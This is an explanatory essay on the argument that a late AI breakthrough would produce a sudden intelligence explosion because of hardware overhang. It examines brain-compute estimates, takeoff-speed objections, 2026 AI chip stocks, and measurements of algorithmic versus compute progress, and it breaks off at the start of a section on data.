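# A late, sharp AI singularity: how likely it is, and whether today's software limits can be removed

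## What is a late, sharp singularity, and where does the idea come from?

A late, sharp singularity is one way artificial intelligence (AI) might overtake humans. In this scenario, computers powerful enough to run a human-level AI become cheap years or decades before anyone knows how to program one. When somebody finds the missing ideas, the world already has far more computing power than one such system needs, so AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or months, with little warning.

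Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented the argument for this scenario in their talk *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, at a philosophy conference in Munich in October 2010. Shulman was at the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI, and Sandberg was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The next day Sandberg summarized the argument on his blog, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They argued that an early singularity should be slower and easier to foresee than a late one, but not that a singularity will happen.

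In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) noted that people use the word "singularity" loosely for technological change so fast that its consequences become unpredictable, and very strictly for speed and intelligence that go to infinity. He took its core sense to be a more moderate one, the "intelligence explosion". Here, too, both terms mean a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

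### The hardware argument

Good's reasoning does not depend on a date. Other writers tried to get one from the falling price of computers, and Sandberg condensed their case into three premises:

1. Moore's law, the trend by which the computing power of chips doubles every couple of years, will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, researchers will need at most 30 more years to build human-level AI.
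3. Human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion is that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070, though the dates are illustrative. In the abstract of the conference paper, Shulman and Sandberg allow two decades for developing the software and give a date before 2060 for human-level AI.

The best-known attempt to fill in the first premise is the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job resembles that of a robot's vision program. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.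 Moravec expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030. He estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but argued that AI research would have to wait until enough computing power was affordable, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do.

Moravec supported the second premise with his reading of AI's history. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers had less money for each machine and kept working at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec rated as barely insect power, and their programs stagnated. After 1990 the power available to them began to double every year, and programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. In his view, the ideas had mostly been good enough but the machines had been too weak. In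 *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter described the resulting optimism as a belief that the hardware would arrive in 20 to 30 years and that software "will not lag far behind".

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already worked out what might come after. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost ten million dollars at the time, and assumed that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines, roughly a match for the world's computer scientists, would then cost 100 million dollars by 2025. Two equations describe what happens from that point. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, starting at 1; let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1; and let *R* be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then

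dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

Money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper, and more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. (The constant *A* is about 0.173, which gives the usual four-year halving as long as *c* stays at 1.) Put together, the equations become

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Growth now depends on the square of *c*, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the original community. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near the end, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

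Sandberg found the premise about cheap hardware "pretty plausible" and the premise about an explosion "moderately plausible". The case for an explosion does not rest on Solomonoff's equations. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, pointed out that software can run at whatever speed the hardware allows, that a second copy of an AI needs no further research, and that developers can edit and test an AI far faster than anyone can train a scientist. They also pointed out that an AI better than its programmers at AI design can improve its own ability to design AI. The argument is weakest at the step from hardware to human-level AI.

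### The objection: hardware does not supply the software

A faster computer still needs the right program. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by the online magazine Edge in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described "a reverse Moore's Law", in which software grew slower and more bloated as processors improved. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. The job had taken an hour ten years earlier, but now took all night on a far better machine. Part of the cause is mathematical, since for many algorithms a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome such difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

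Chalmers, who thought an intelligence explosion quite possible, reached a similar view from the history of AI. He thought the biggest bottleneck was software, because AI depended on algorithms that nobody was close to discovering. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Chalmers and Sandberg both cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as another doubter. In remarks that the blog post *Hofstadter on AI* reproduces, Hofstadter was glad that the field still had far to go, because quick success would have made him fear that human minds "were not deep".

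Several people on the hardware side agreed with much of this. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay (reprinted as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*) made the term popular, expected that devising the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts". The inventor Ray Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Even Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck was a missing theory, a general account of problem solving. He thought it might take anything from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. So the two camps agreed that AI needs both hardware and software, but disagreed about how long the software would take once the hardware was there.

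### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg asked what each camp should expect if it is right. They spent much of their talk on whether better hardware had made AI better. They found the link weak in many domains but real in some, including chess, text processing and computer vision. Software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

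Sandberg took this as a sign of serial bottlenecks, meaning discoveries that must come one after another, so that extra researchers do little to speed them up. The necessary inventions are rare. Experiments take time, and nobody can plan the next one until the results of the last are in. He thought ten thousand people working for one year would probably not beat a thousand people working for ten. If he was right, progress should be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable.

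The argument about timing then runs as follows:

1. Hardware goes on improving whether or not AI researchers have the ideas they need.
2. An AI's effective intelligence rises with the amount of fast hardware it has. It can run faster, run as a larger system, or run as many copies that work side by side.
3. The more effective intelligence there is at the start, the bigger and faster the intelligence explosion.
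4. If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI about as soon as they can afford a machine able to run it. They have little computing power left over for more copies.
5. If software is the limit, hardware passes the human-equivalent mark and keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they succeed, they have far more computing power than one human-level system needs.

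An optimist about software should therefore expect an early singularity that is gradual at first, because the AIs can multiply only as fast as new hardware arrives. Solomonoff's timetable is similarly gradual, with about ten years between the first human-level machine and the ten thousandth. A pessimist about software should expect a late, very sharp singularity.

The cases differ in their "hardware overhang", the computing power that already exists when a new method arrives, beyond what one human-level system needs to run. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, an overhang means that as soon as one powerful AI exists, many probably do. An overhang could build up quickly. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about a thousandfold in 15 years. If the software took that long to arrive, the money that would once have run one system would run about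 a thousand.

Sandberg added that it looks hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is late but smooth. Spare hardware accumulates while the breakthrough is delayed. Anyone arguing for a late, smooth singularity has to reject a premise, for instance by holding that hardware will stop improving, or that a thousand copies of a new AI would achieve little more than one. It is open to dispute whether the overhang would have the effect Shulman and Sandberg described, and Sandberg himself called the argument "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep".

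### What Sandberg thought people could do

Sandberg worried more about a sharp singularity than a gradual one. He thought most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and the first to succeed would gain so much that everyone would be tempted to skimp on safety. He considered several responses and found problems with each.

One option was to prepare institutions for a breakthrough that might come after long disappointment, with researchers who recognise the risk, incentives that slow the spread of the technology, and limits on arms races. But almost by definition, most groups would not see such a breakthrough coming, and few people keep paying for years to guard against something that looks unlikely. Another option was to slow Moore's law deliberately so that less spare hardware would build up, though Sandberg asked who would want to do that.

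Sandberg also considered bringing on a different singularity sooner through brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. People could speed this up now by working harder on scanning and the relevant neuroscience, and he thought emulations would be easier to keep friendly than other AIs. Insights from the work might also lead to ordinary AI early, while hardware was still scarce, which would be relatively good news in this scenario. But the neuroscience might stall, and then emulation would have its own software limit and overhang.

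If missing software is what makes a late breakthrough dangerous, the remaining and most direct response is for researchers to try to find that software now, before the overhang grows. Sandberg discussed this only briefly, calling it "presumably very hard" because "if it was easily doable somebody would have done it".

### "Late", "sharp" and "now"

A *software limit* is a missing idea or method that stops AI from gaining an ability even when enough computing power is available. "Software" here has nearly the same broad meaning as in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which uses the word for every source of AI progress except more computing power, including algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model.

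*Late* means well after the hardware for human-level AI has become affordable, whatever the calendar year. A breakthrough in 2045 would be late if brain-scale computing became cheap in 2025, but one in 2071 would be early if chip progress stalled and the hardware became cheap only in 2070. *Sharp* means that AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable in weeks or months, with little warning from earlier trends. Some writers allow more time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI going from human-level to superintelligent in "a few months or years", and the slower end of that range would not count as sharp.

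The most confusing phrase is "we can remove the software limits now", which people use for three different claims. It may mean that a program nobody has yet written would give existing machines the missing ability. It may be a forecast that ordinary research will soon remove the limits. Or it may mean that deliberately putting more money, people or AI systems into research would bring the breakthrough noticeably sooner.

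Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the program would run on today's machines but depends on six discoveries, each of which needs the one before, then the software limits can be removed on present hardware, but doubling the number of researchers might hardly speed up the work. If the breakthrough is two years away whatever anybody does, then the forecast is right, but a crash programme would waste money.

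Sandberg's proposal helps only if people who set out to remove the limits would do so noticeably sooner than they otherwise would. He doubts this because nobody had removed them by 2010. That is some evidence that the job was not easy, but a job that is far from easy can still be done with ten years of well-funded work.

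## Why would a later breakthrough be more sudden?

A later breakthrough would be more sudden because more hardware would already be available to run the AI. To estimate the effect, suppose that one copy of the first human-level AI fills the largest machine its developers can afford. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* gave as examples the future counterparts of Google's servers and of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then building for the US government.

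### The arithmetic of a delay

Let *g* be the factor by which a project's affordable computing power grows each year. Let *T* be the number of years between the day a big enough machine becomes affordable and the day the software arrives. On that day the project can run

copies = *g*ᵀ.

If hardware doubles every two years, *g* is about 1.41. A project can then run 32 copies at once if its software comes ten years late, and 1,024 if it comes twenty years late.

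The delay does not give anyone more copies on a given date. Suppose the hardware is good enough in 2030. If the software is ready too, there is one copy in 2030, two in 2032 and 32 in 2040. If the software is ten years late, there are no copies until 2040, and then there are 32. The late case lacks the decade in which people would have worked alongside a few AIs and learned what goes wrong with them. (The early case would probably be well ahead by 2040, since its AIs would have spent ten years helping to improve hardware and software.)

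A doubling every two years is only a convenient assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from a research group that tracks the industry, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, a little slower than the assumption. But companies also spend more on chips every year, so the total amount of compute, meaning the computing power available for AI, grows much faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A project that kept a constant share of that growing total would have far more room for copies than one with a fixed budget:

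| Software arrives late by | Fixed budget, chips 30% better value each year | Fixed budget, doubling every two years | Constant share of a total that grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 copies | 6 copies | 98 copies |
| 10 years | 14 copies | 32 copies | 9,537 copies |
| 20 years | 190 copies | 1,024 copies | 91 million copies |

The bottom of the last column is not a forecast. Most of the 2.5-fold growth comes from spending, which the biggest cloud companies have been raising by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Ten more years of 70% growth would bring it to about 200 trillion dollars a year, more than world output today. Over short periods, though, growth has been even faster than the table assumes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from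 the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had found a new method at the end of that period instead of the start, it would have had 16 times as much hardware to run it on.

Whether a given number of copies causes a sudden change depends on how many people already do the same work. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Another 32 copies would hardly speed anything up, while 1,024 would be like a new competitor with a good research staff. So with a fixed budget and one copy per machine at the start, even a ten-year delay gives a rather modest jump. The argument works only if the delay is longer, growth is faster, or the first system is small enough that many copies fit on the machine from the start.

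### How much hardware is waiting in 2026?

Moravec's figure for the brain came from scaling up an estimate for the retina. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. It gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) per second. A second method, like Moravec's, scales up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate. Another calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the least energy that physics allows for a computation.

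Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He also warned that the numbers are rough and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Nvidia rates one H100 chip, introduced in 2022, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low, 8-bit precision that AI companies now commonly use. On paper, one chip therefore performs as many operations per second as two brains at Carlsmith's central estimate. Google's newer TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database.

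For the world as a whole, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation takes six months instead of three. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of total compute at 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gives figures that imply about 44 million as early as July, though they seem to count some data centres still under construction. With 40 million as a round number, the world's AI chips could run the following numbers of brain-sized systems:

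| Operations per second to match a brain | H100s per brain | Systems that the world's AI chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the plausible range) | 0.005 | 8 billion |
| 10¹⁵ (central estimate) | 0.5 | 80 million |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the plausible range) | 50 | 800,000 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to be too little) | 500,000 | 80 |

The table uses the chips' peak speed, which they rarely sustain. It also leaves out memory, which Carlsmith noted is often the tighter limit. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, and had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much would take 125,000 of them. Copies of an AI can share one stored set of connections unless each copy has to learn something different. Memory may therefore set a minimum size for the installation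 without each extra copy needing the same amount again.

By this measure, the hardware has been affordable since at least 2020, when a chip with a tenth of the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain cost about $10,000. Ten of them would have matched a brain for $100,000. If that estimate is right and somebody now found a program as efficient as the brain, the breakthrough would come at least six years after the hardware became affordable, and the hardware overhang would be enough to run tens of millions of copies. But nobody knows how to write such a program, and the count assumes that all the hardware could be switched to it at once.

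### Could a new method use all of it?

Someone has to produce the program before anyone can copy it. Current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer runs a system repeatedly on examples and adjusts it each time. This takes far more computation than using the finished system. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but needed about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. If the new method also learns this way, a breakthrough counts as late only if it comes after training becomes affordable, which may be decades after running the finished system becomes affordable. The overhang is then smaller than the table suggests. It would be largest if the missing idea let a machine learn from as little experience as a child needs.

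The chips are also busy. The five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest likely serves smaller AI companies, the systems that choose social media posts and ads, and fields such as biology and robotics. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

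None of this would protect the current uses for long if the new method were good enough. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. That is less than $6 an hour per H100-equivalent. If one chip could do the work of a researcher, its user could outbid almost anyone. There are also few owners to persuade, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

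Contracts, secrecy and the owners' own plans might still slow the redirection of chips, so in the first weeks a developer could count only on the hardware it already controlled. But OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would alone have been enough for more than three million brain-sized systems at Carlsmith's central estimate. These obstacles therefore reduce the overhang a good deal but don't remove it.

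### Christiano's argument from precursors

A stronger objection is that weaker AI will already have put the hardware to use. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. So before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably have built one nearly as good, and it will already have changed the world a great deal. On this basis, Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

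By this argument, the effect of the overhang depends on what the machines were doing before the new AI arrived. Suppose the software arrives when there are enough machines to run 10,000 copies. If those machines were idle, the breakthrough adds 10,000 workers where there were none. If they were already running AIs that did 80% as much useful work as the new one, the breakthrough raises their output by only 25%.

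The usual reply is that there may be no slightly worse version of the missing insight. A lump of uranium just under the critical mass does not produce a slightly smaller nuclear explosion. Similarly, an AI built shortly before the insight would be unable to use the spare hardware well, however much of it there was. Christiano is right about the overhang if AI ability rises bit by bit as researchers add improvements, while Shulman and Sandberg are right if it stays low until the last ingredient is in place.

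The growth of the hardware itself gives Christiano some support. The present boom began after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and people found it useful. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, and the revenue and investment that language models attracted have paid for much of the expansion since. If AI had continued to disappoint, companies would have had little reason to buy millions of AI chips, and the spare hardware would have been mostly ordinary computers, whose power grew more slowly. So the fastest growth in the first table tends to go together with useful precursors, which make the breakthrough less of a jump. A very large overhang and a jump from almost nothing are therefore unlikely to occur together. The main exception would be a new method that did much better than language models on the chips that companies had bought for them.

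### Would an early breakthrough be gradual?

Shulman and Sandberg also claimed that an early singularity would start gradually, because there would be no spare hardware to run a second copy of the AI. The large amount of computing power that training requires counts against this claim too, because a developer that has just trained a system can use the same computers to run many copies of it.

The number of copies the training hardware could run can be calculated from the training run. If training took *C* operations over *t* seconds, the hardware performs *C*/*t* operations per second. If running one copy takes *f* operations per second, the same hardware can run *C*/(*t* × *f*) copies. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, gives the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If that took 90 days, the hardware performed 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If a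 future human-level system were trained with the same number of operations over the same period, and each copy needed Carlsmith's central estimate of operations per second, the hardware could run 120,000 copies. At the high end of Carlsmith's range, it could still run 1,200. All of these copies would be available on the day training ended, even if the developer could not have afforded the training a month earlier.

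Chan and colleagues reached an even larger number without using the brain at all. They asked how many researchers' worth of work a leading developer could get from its computers if AI reached expert level:

1. The computing power that OpenAI has for running its models is enough to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. (A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word.)
2. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a person.
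3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2 × 10⁷, the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

Since the number of tokens per working day is uncertain, they let it range from 50,000 to 5 million, which gives between 2 million and 200 million researchers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power to run about three million systems at Carlsmith's central figure, and its capacity has grown since. The results of the two calculations are therefore within about a factor of ten of each other, despite quite different inputs.

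Both rest on generous assumptions. The estimate of 20 million assumes that OpenAI would use all its computing power for running models on research, leaving none for customers. The eight-hour runs come from models that were not yet as good as experts, and an expert-level system may need to produce many more tokens to do the same day's work. Most importantly, Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI will need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Current models often do better on hard problems when they reason at greater length, so the first AI to match the best researchers may do so by using an enormous amount of computation on each task. If it needed a thousand times as much, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000. Another factor of ten would make the AI workforce about as big as the human one, and from there it could grow only as developers added chips or made the software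 more efficient, which would be the gradual start Sandberg expected.

A long delay still makes a breakthrough more sudden, because it multiplies the number of copies the developer can run at the start. But the multiplication matters less when that number is already large. Ten years of two-year doublings would turn 20 million AI researchers into 640 million. Going from a few thousand people to 20 million AI researchers is probably the bigger shock, and it needs no delay. So even if human-level AI arrives early, the start may not be gradual.

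### How could a late singularity be smooth?

Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could argue for a late but smooth singularity. The arithmetic above suggests one argument, that the first human-level AI might need more hardware if it arrived later. Hardware and software can partly replace each other, and Carlsmith mentions curves that join the combinations of the two that give the same performance. As computers improve, researchers can reach human level with cruder programs, and somebody will probably find a crude program before an elegant one. The first success may then need all of the largest affordable machine, even if a perfect program could have run on a much smaller one twenty years earlier.

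In that case the overhang still exists, but researchers can use it only by making the program more efficient. Suppose the first version uses a thousand times as much computation as it needs, which is about the increase that twenty years of doubling every two years would provide. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly thanks to better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction would take between about one year and a little over three. That is quick by the standards of most technologies, but slower than the weeks or months that "sharp" means here. It would go faster if the new AIs did much of the work themselves.

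Sandberg himself attributes the delay to serial bottlenecks. If these hold back human researchers, they should also hold back AI researchers, at least partly. A large overhang lets a developer run thousands of copies in parallel, but if the next advance also depends on a chain of discoveries, most of the copies will be waiting for the same result.

Shulman and Sandberg could answer that hardware can also make a single AI think faster, which shortens every thinking step in the chain. It shortens the experiments less. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new model and a full training run, there could be at most four generations a year, no matter how many copies of the AI worked on the design. Developers might avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, or by finding methods that need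 less training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

Hardware might also stop improving so quickly. Epoch AI's figures make this a realistic possibility, because the growth in spending behind most of the recent increase can't continue for another decade unless AI transforms the economy first. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years, but by a smaller percentage each year. The overhang would then be bigger for a breakthrough in 2045 than for one in 2035, but not thousands of times bigger.

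## Is AI held back by software or by computing power?

Both software and computing power have held AI back. By one recent estimate, a little over half of the progress in leading AI models came from better software and the rest from more computing power, though the true share could be far from half. In 2010, software seemed to be the only limit, because the billionfold gain in hardware cited in *Why early singularities are softer* had not brought a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

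That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Later measurements suggest that each tenfold increase in computing power raises an AI's ability by a roughly fixed amount. A billionfold increase would therefore bring nine such gains, rather than a billionfold gain in intelligence, even if hardware were the only limit. Much of the new hardware also never reached AI researchers, who, as Moravec pointed out, used very weak machines until about 1990.

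A better test is to compare how much software and hardware each contributed to progress on a single task. Katja Grace did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) for problems including chess, Go and factoring large numbers. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison for neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. They found that by 2019, training a network to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation. Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains would make training to that accuracy almost 500 times cheaper.

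### How researchers separate the two

Most later studies also measure *training efficiency*, by estimating how much compute each year's methods need to reach a fixed level of ability. If the compute needed falls from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, software has improved tenfold.

The difficulty is to find a measure of ability that lasts. Leading models soon get nearly full marks on any given benchmark, as researchers call the standard tests, while older models score close to zero on the harder tests that replace it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting many tests on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score follows the formula

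score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

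To separate software from compute, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

C = k ln F + b.

*F* is the number of operations used to train a model, *k* is how much ability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. Comparing models that differ in size but share the same methods and data gives an estimate of *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average of 0.168. That value was then used to calculate *b* for other models with known training compute. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so a given level of ability took about six times less compute each year (a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)).

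By the same numbers, if software alone adds about 0.3 units a year, it accounts for a little over half of the total 0.55, and larger training runs account for the rest. But this split depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only twelve Llama models. The first Llama family gives a software gain of 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Software's share of the progress could then be anything from a fifth to nine tenths.

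Other estimates vary just as much. A 2026 Epoch AI review collected several, whose error ranges together stretch from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and because models tuned for benchmarks may be worse at other things. Statistical assumptions matter too. An influential 2024 study, which Ho also led, found a threefold gain a year, but it assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The review's own estimate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

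Some of the highest figures measure something slightly different, which is how quickly developers can catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one. That greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a level somebody else has already reached, but it does not help the leader go further.

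Even if software efficiency only doubled each year, it would grow much faster than the cost-effectiveness of AI chips, which rises 30% a year. Software has therefore improved faster than hardware, measured by what one dollar or one chip can do. Their contributions to AI progress are closer to equal because developers have also bought far more chips.

### How much of the software gain depends on scale?

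The visible changes in AI software don't easily explain a tenfold gain in efficiency every year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's reviewer thought that "seems crazy", since the two designs are not very different.

The 2024 study implied that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind that gain. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

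They began with refinements to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These included changes to how the network tracks word order, the formula inside each artificial neuron, the steps that keep its internal signals within a steady range, and the rules for adjusting its numbers during training. Most of these changes saved less than half of the compute, and some saved almost nothing. The savings also overlapped. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern design would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the design that preceded the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

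Their proposed explanation is that the most important innovations help large models much more than small ones. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and keep a running memory of it. A transformer lets each word draw directly on all the words before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a series of sizes and compared their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

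The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose that the rest falls as A/Cᵃ for the old design and B/Cᵇ for the new one, where *C* now stands for compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match the new design, the old one needs

(A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

times as much compute. This factor grows with *C*. If *b* were a quarter larger than *a*, for example, the new design's advantage would double every time compute grew 16-fold. At small scale the two curves lie close together, so the transformer looks like a modest improvement.

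A different rule for dividing up the training budget had a similar effect. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers with more compute to put most of it into a bigger model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that developers should increase the amount of training text just as fast. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but they diverge for much larger models. (DeepMind named its model Chinchilla, and researchers now call its rule "Chinchilla scaling".)

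When the estimates are extended to 2023 training budgets, the transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, and everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule supply 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Better data or many small improvements might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000.

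So measured efficiency can rise steadily without a steady flow of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same improved type of transformer, one that uses only part of its network for each word, with more computing power every year. Its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Developers with little computing power have also gained much less than the headline figures. At 10¹⁶ operations, the innovations since 2012 may have brought only a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement from a decade of Moore's law.

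The weak point of the estimates is extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million adjustable numbers, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Epoch AI pointed out that the estimates extend the measured trend by a factor of about 100,000. Over that range, a small error in the trend's slope produces a large error in the estimates. The LSTMs may also have underperformed because researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs.

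How much this distorts a measurement also depends on the baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the distortion is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, against their own recent methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, which looks like a 3.3-fold gain. With only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might have matched the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The yearly comparison therefore exaggerates the gain only slightly, unlike a comparison with the methods of 2012, which exaggerates it enormously. However, Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and they have not published the data that would settle it.

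### Better data

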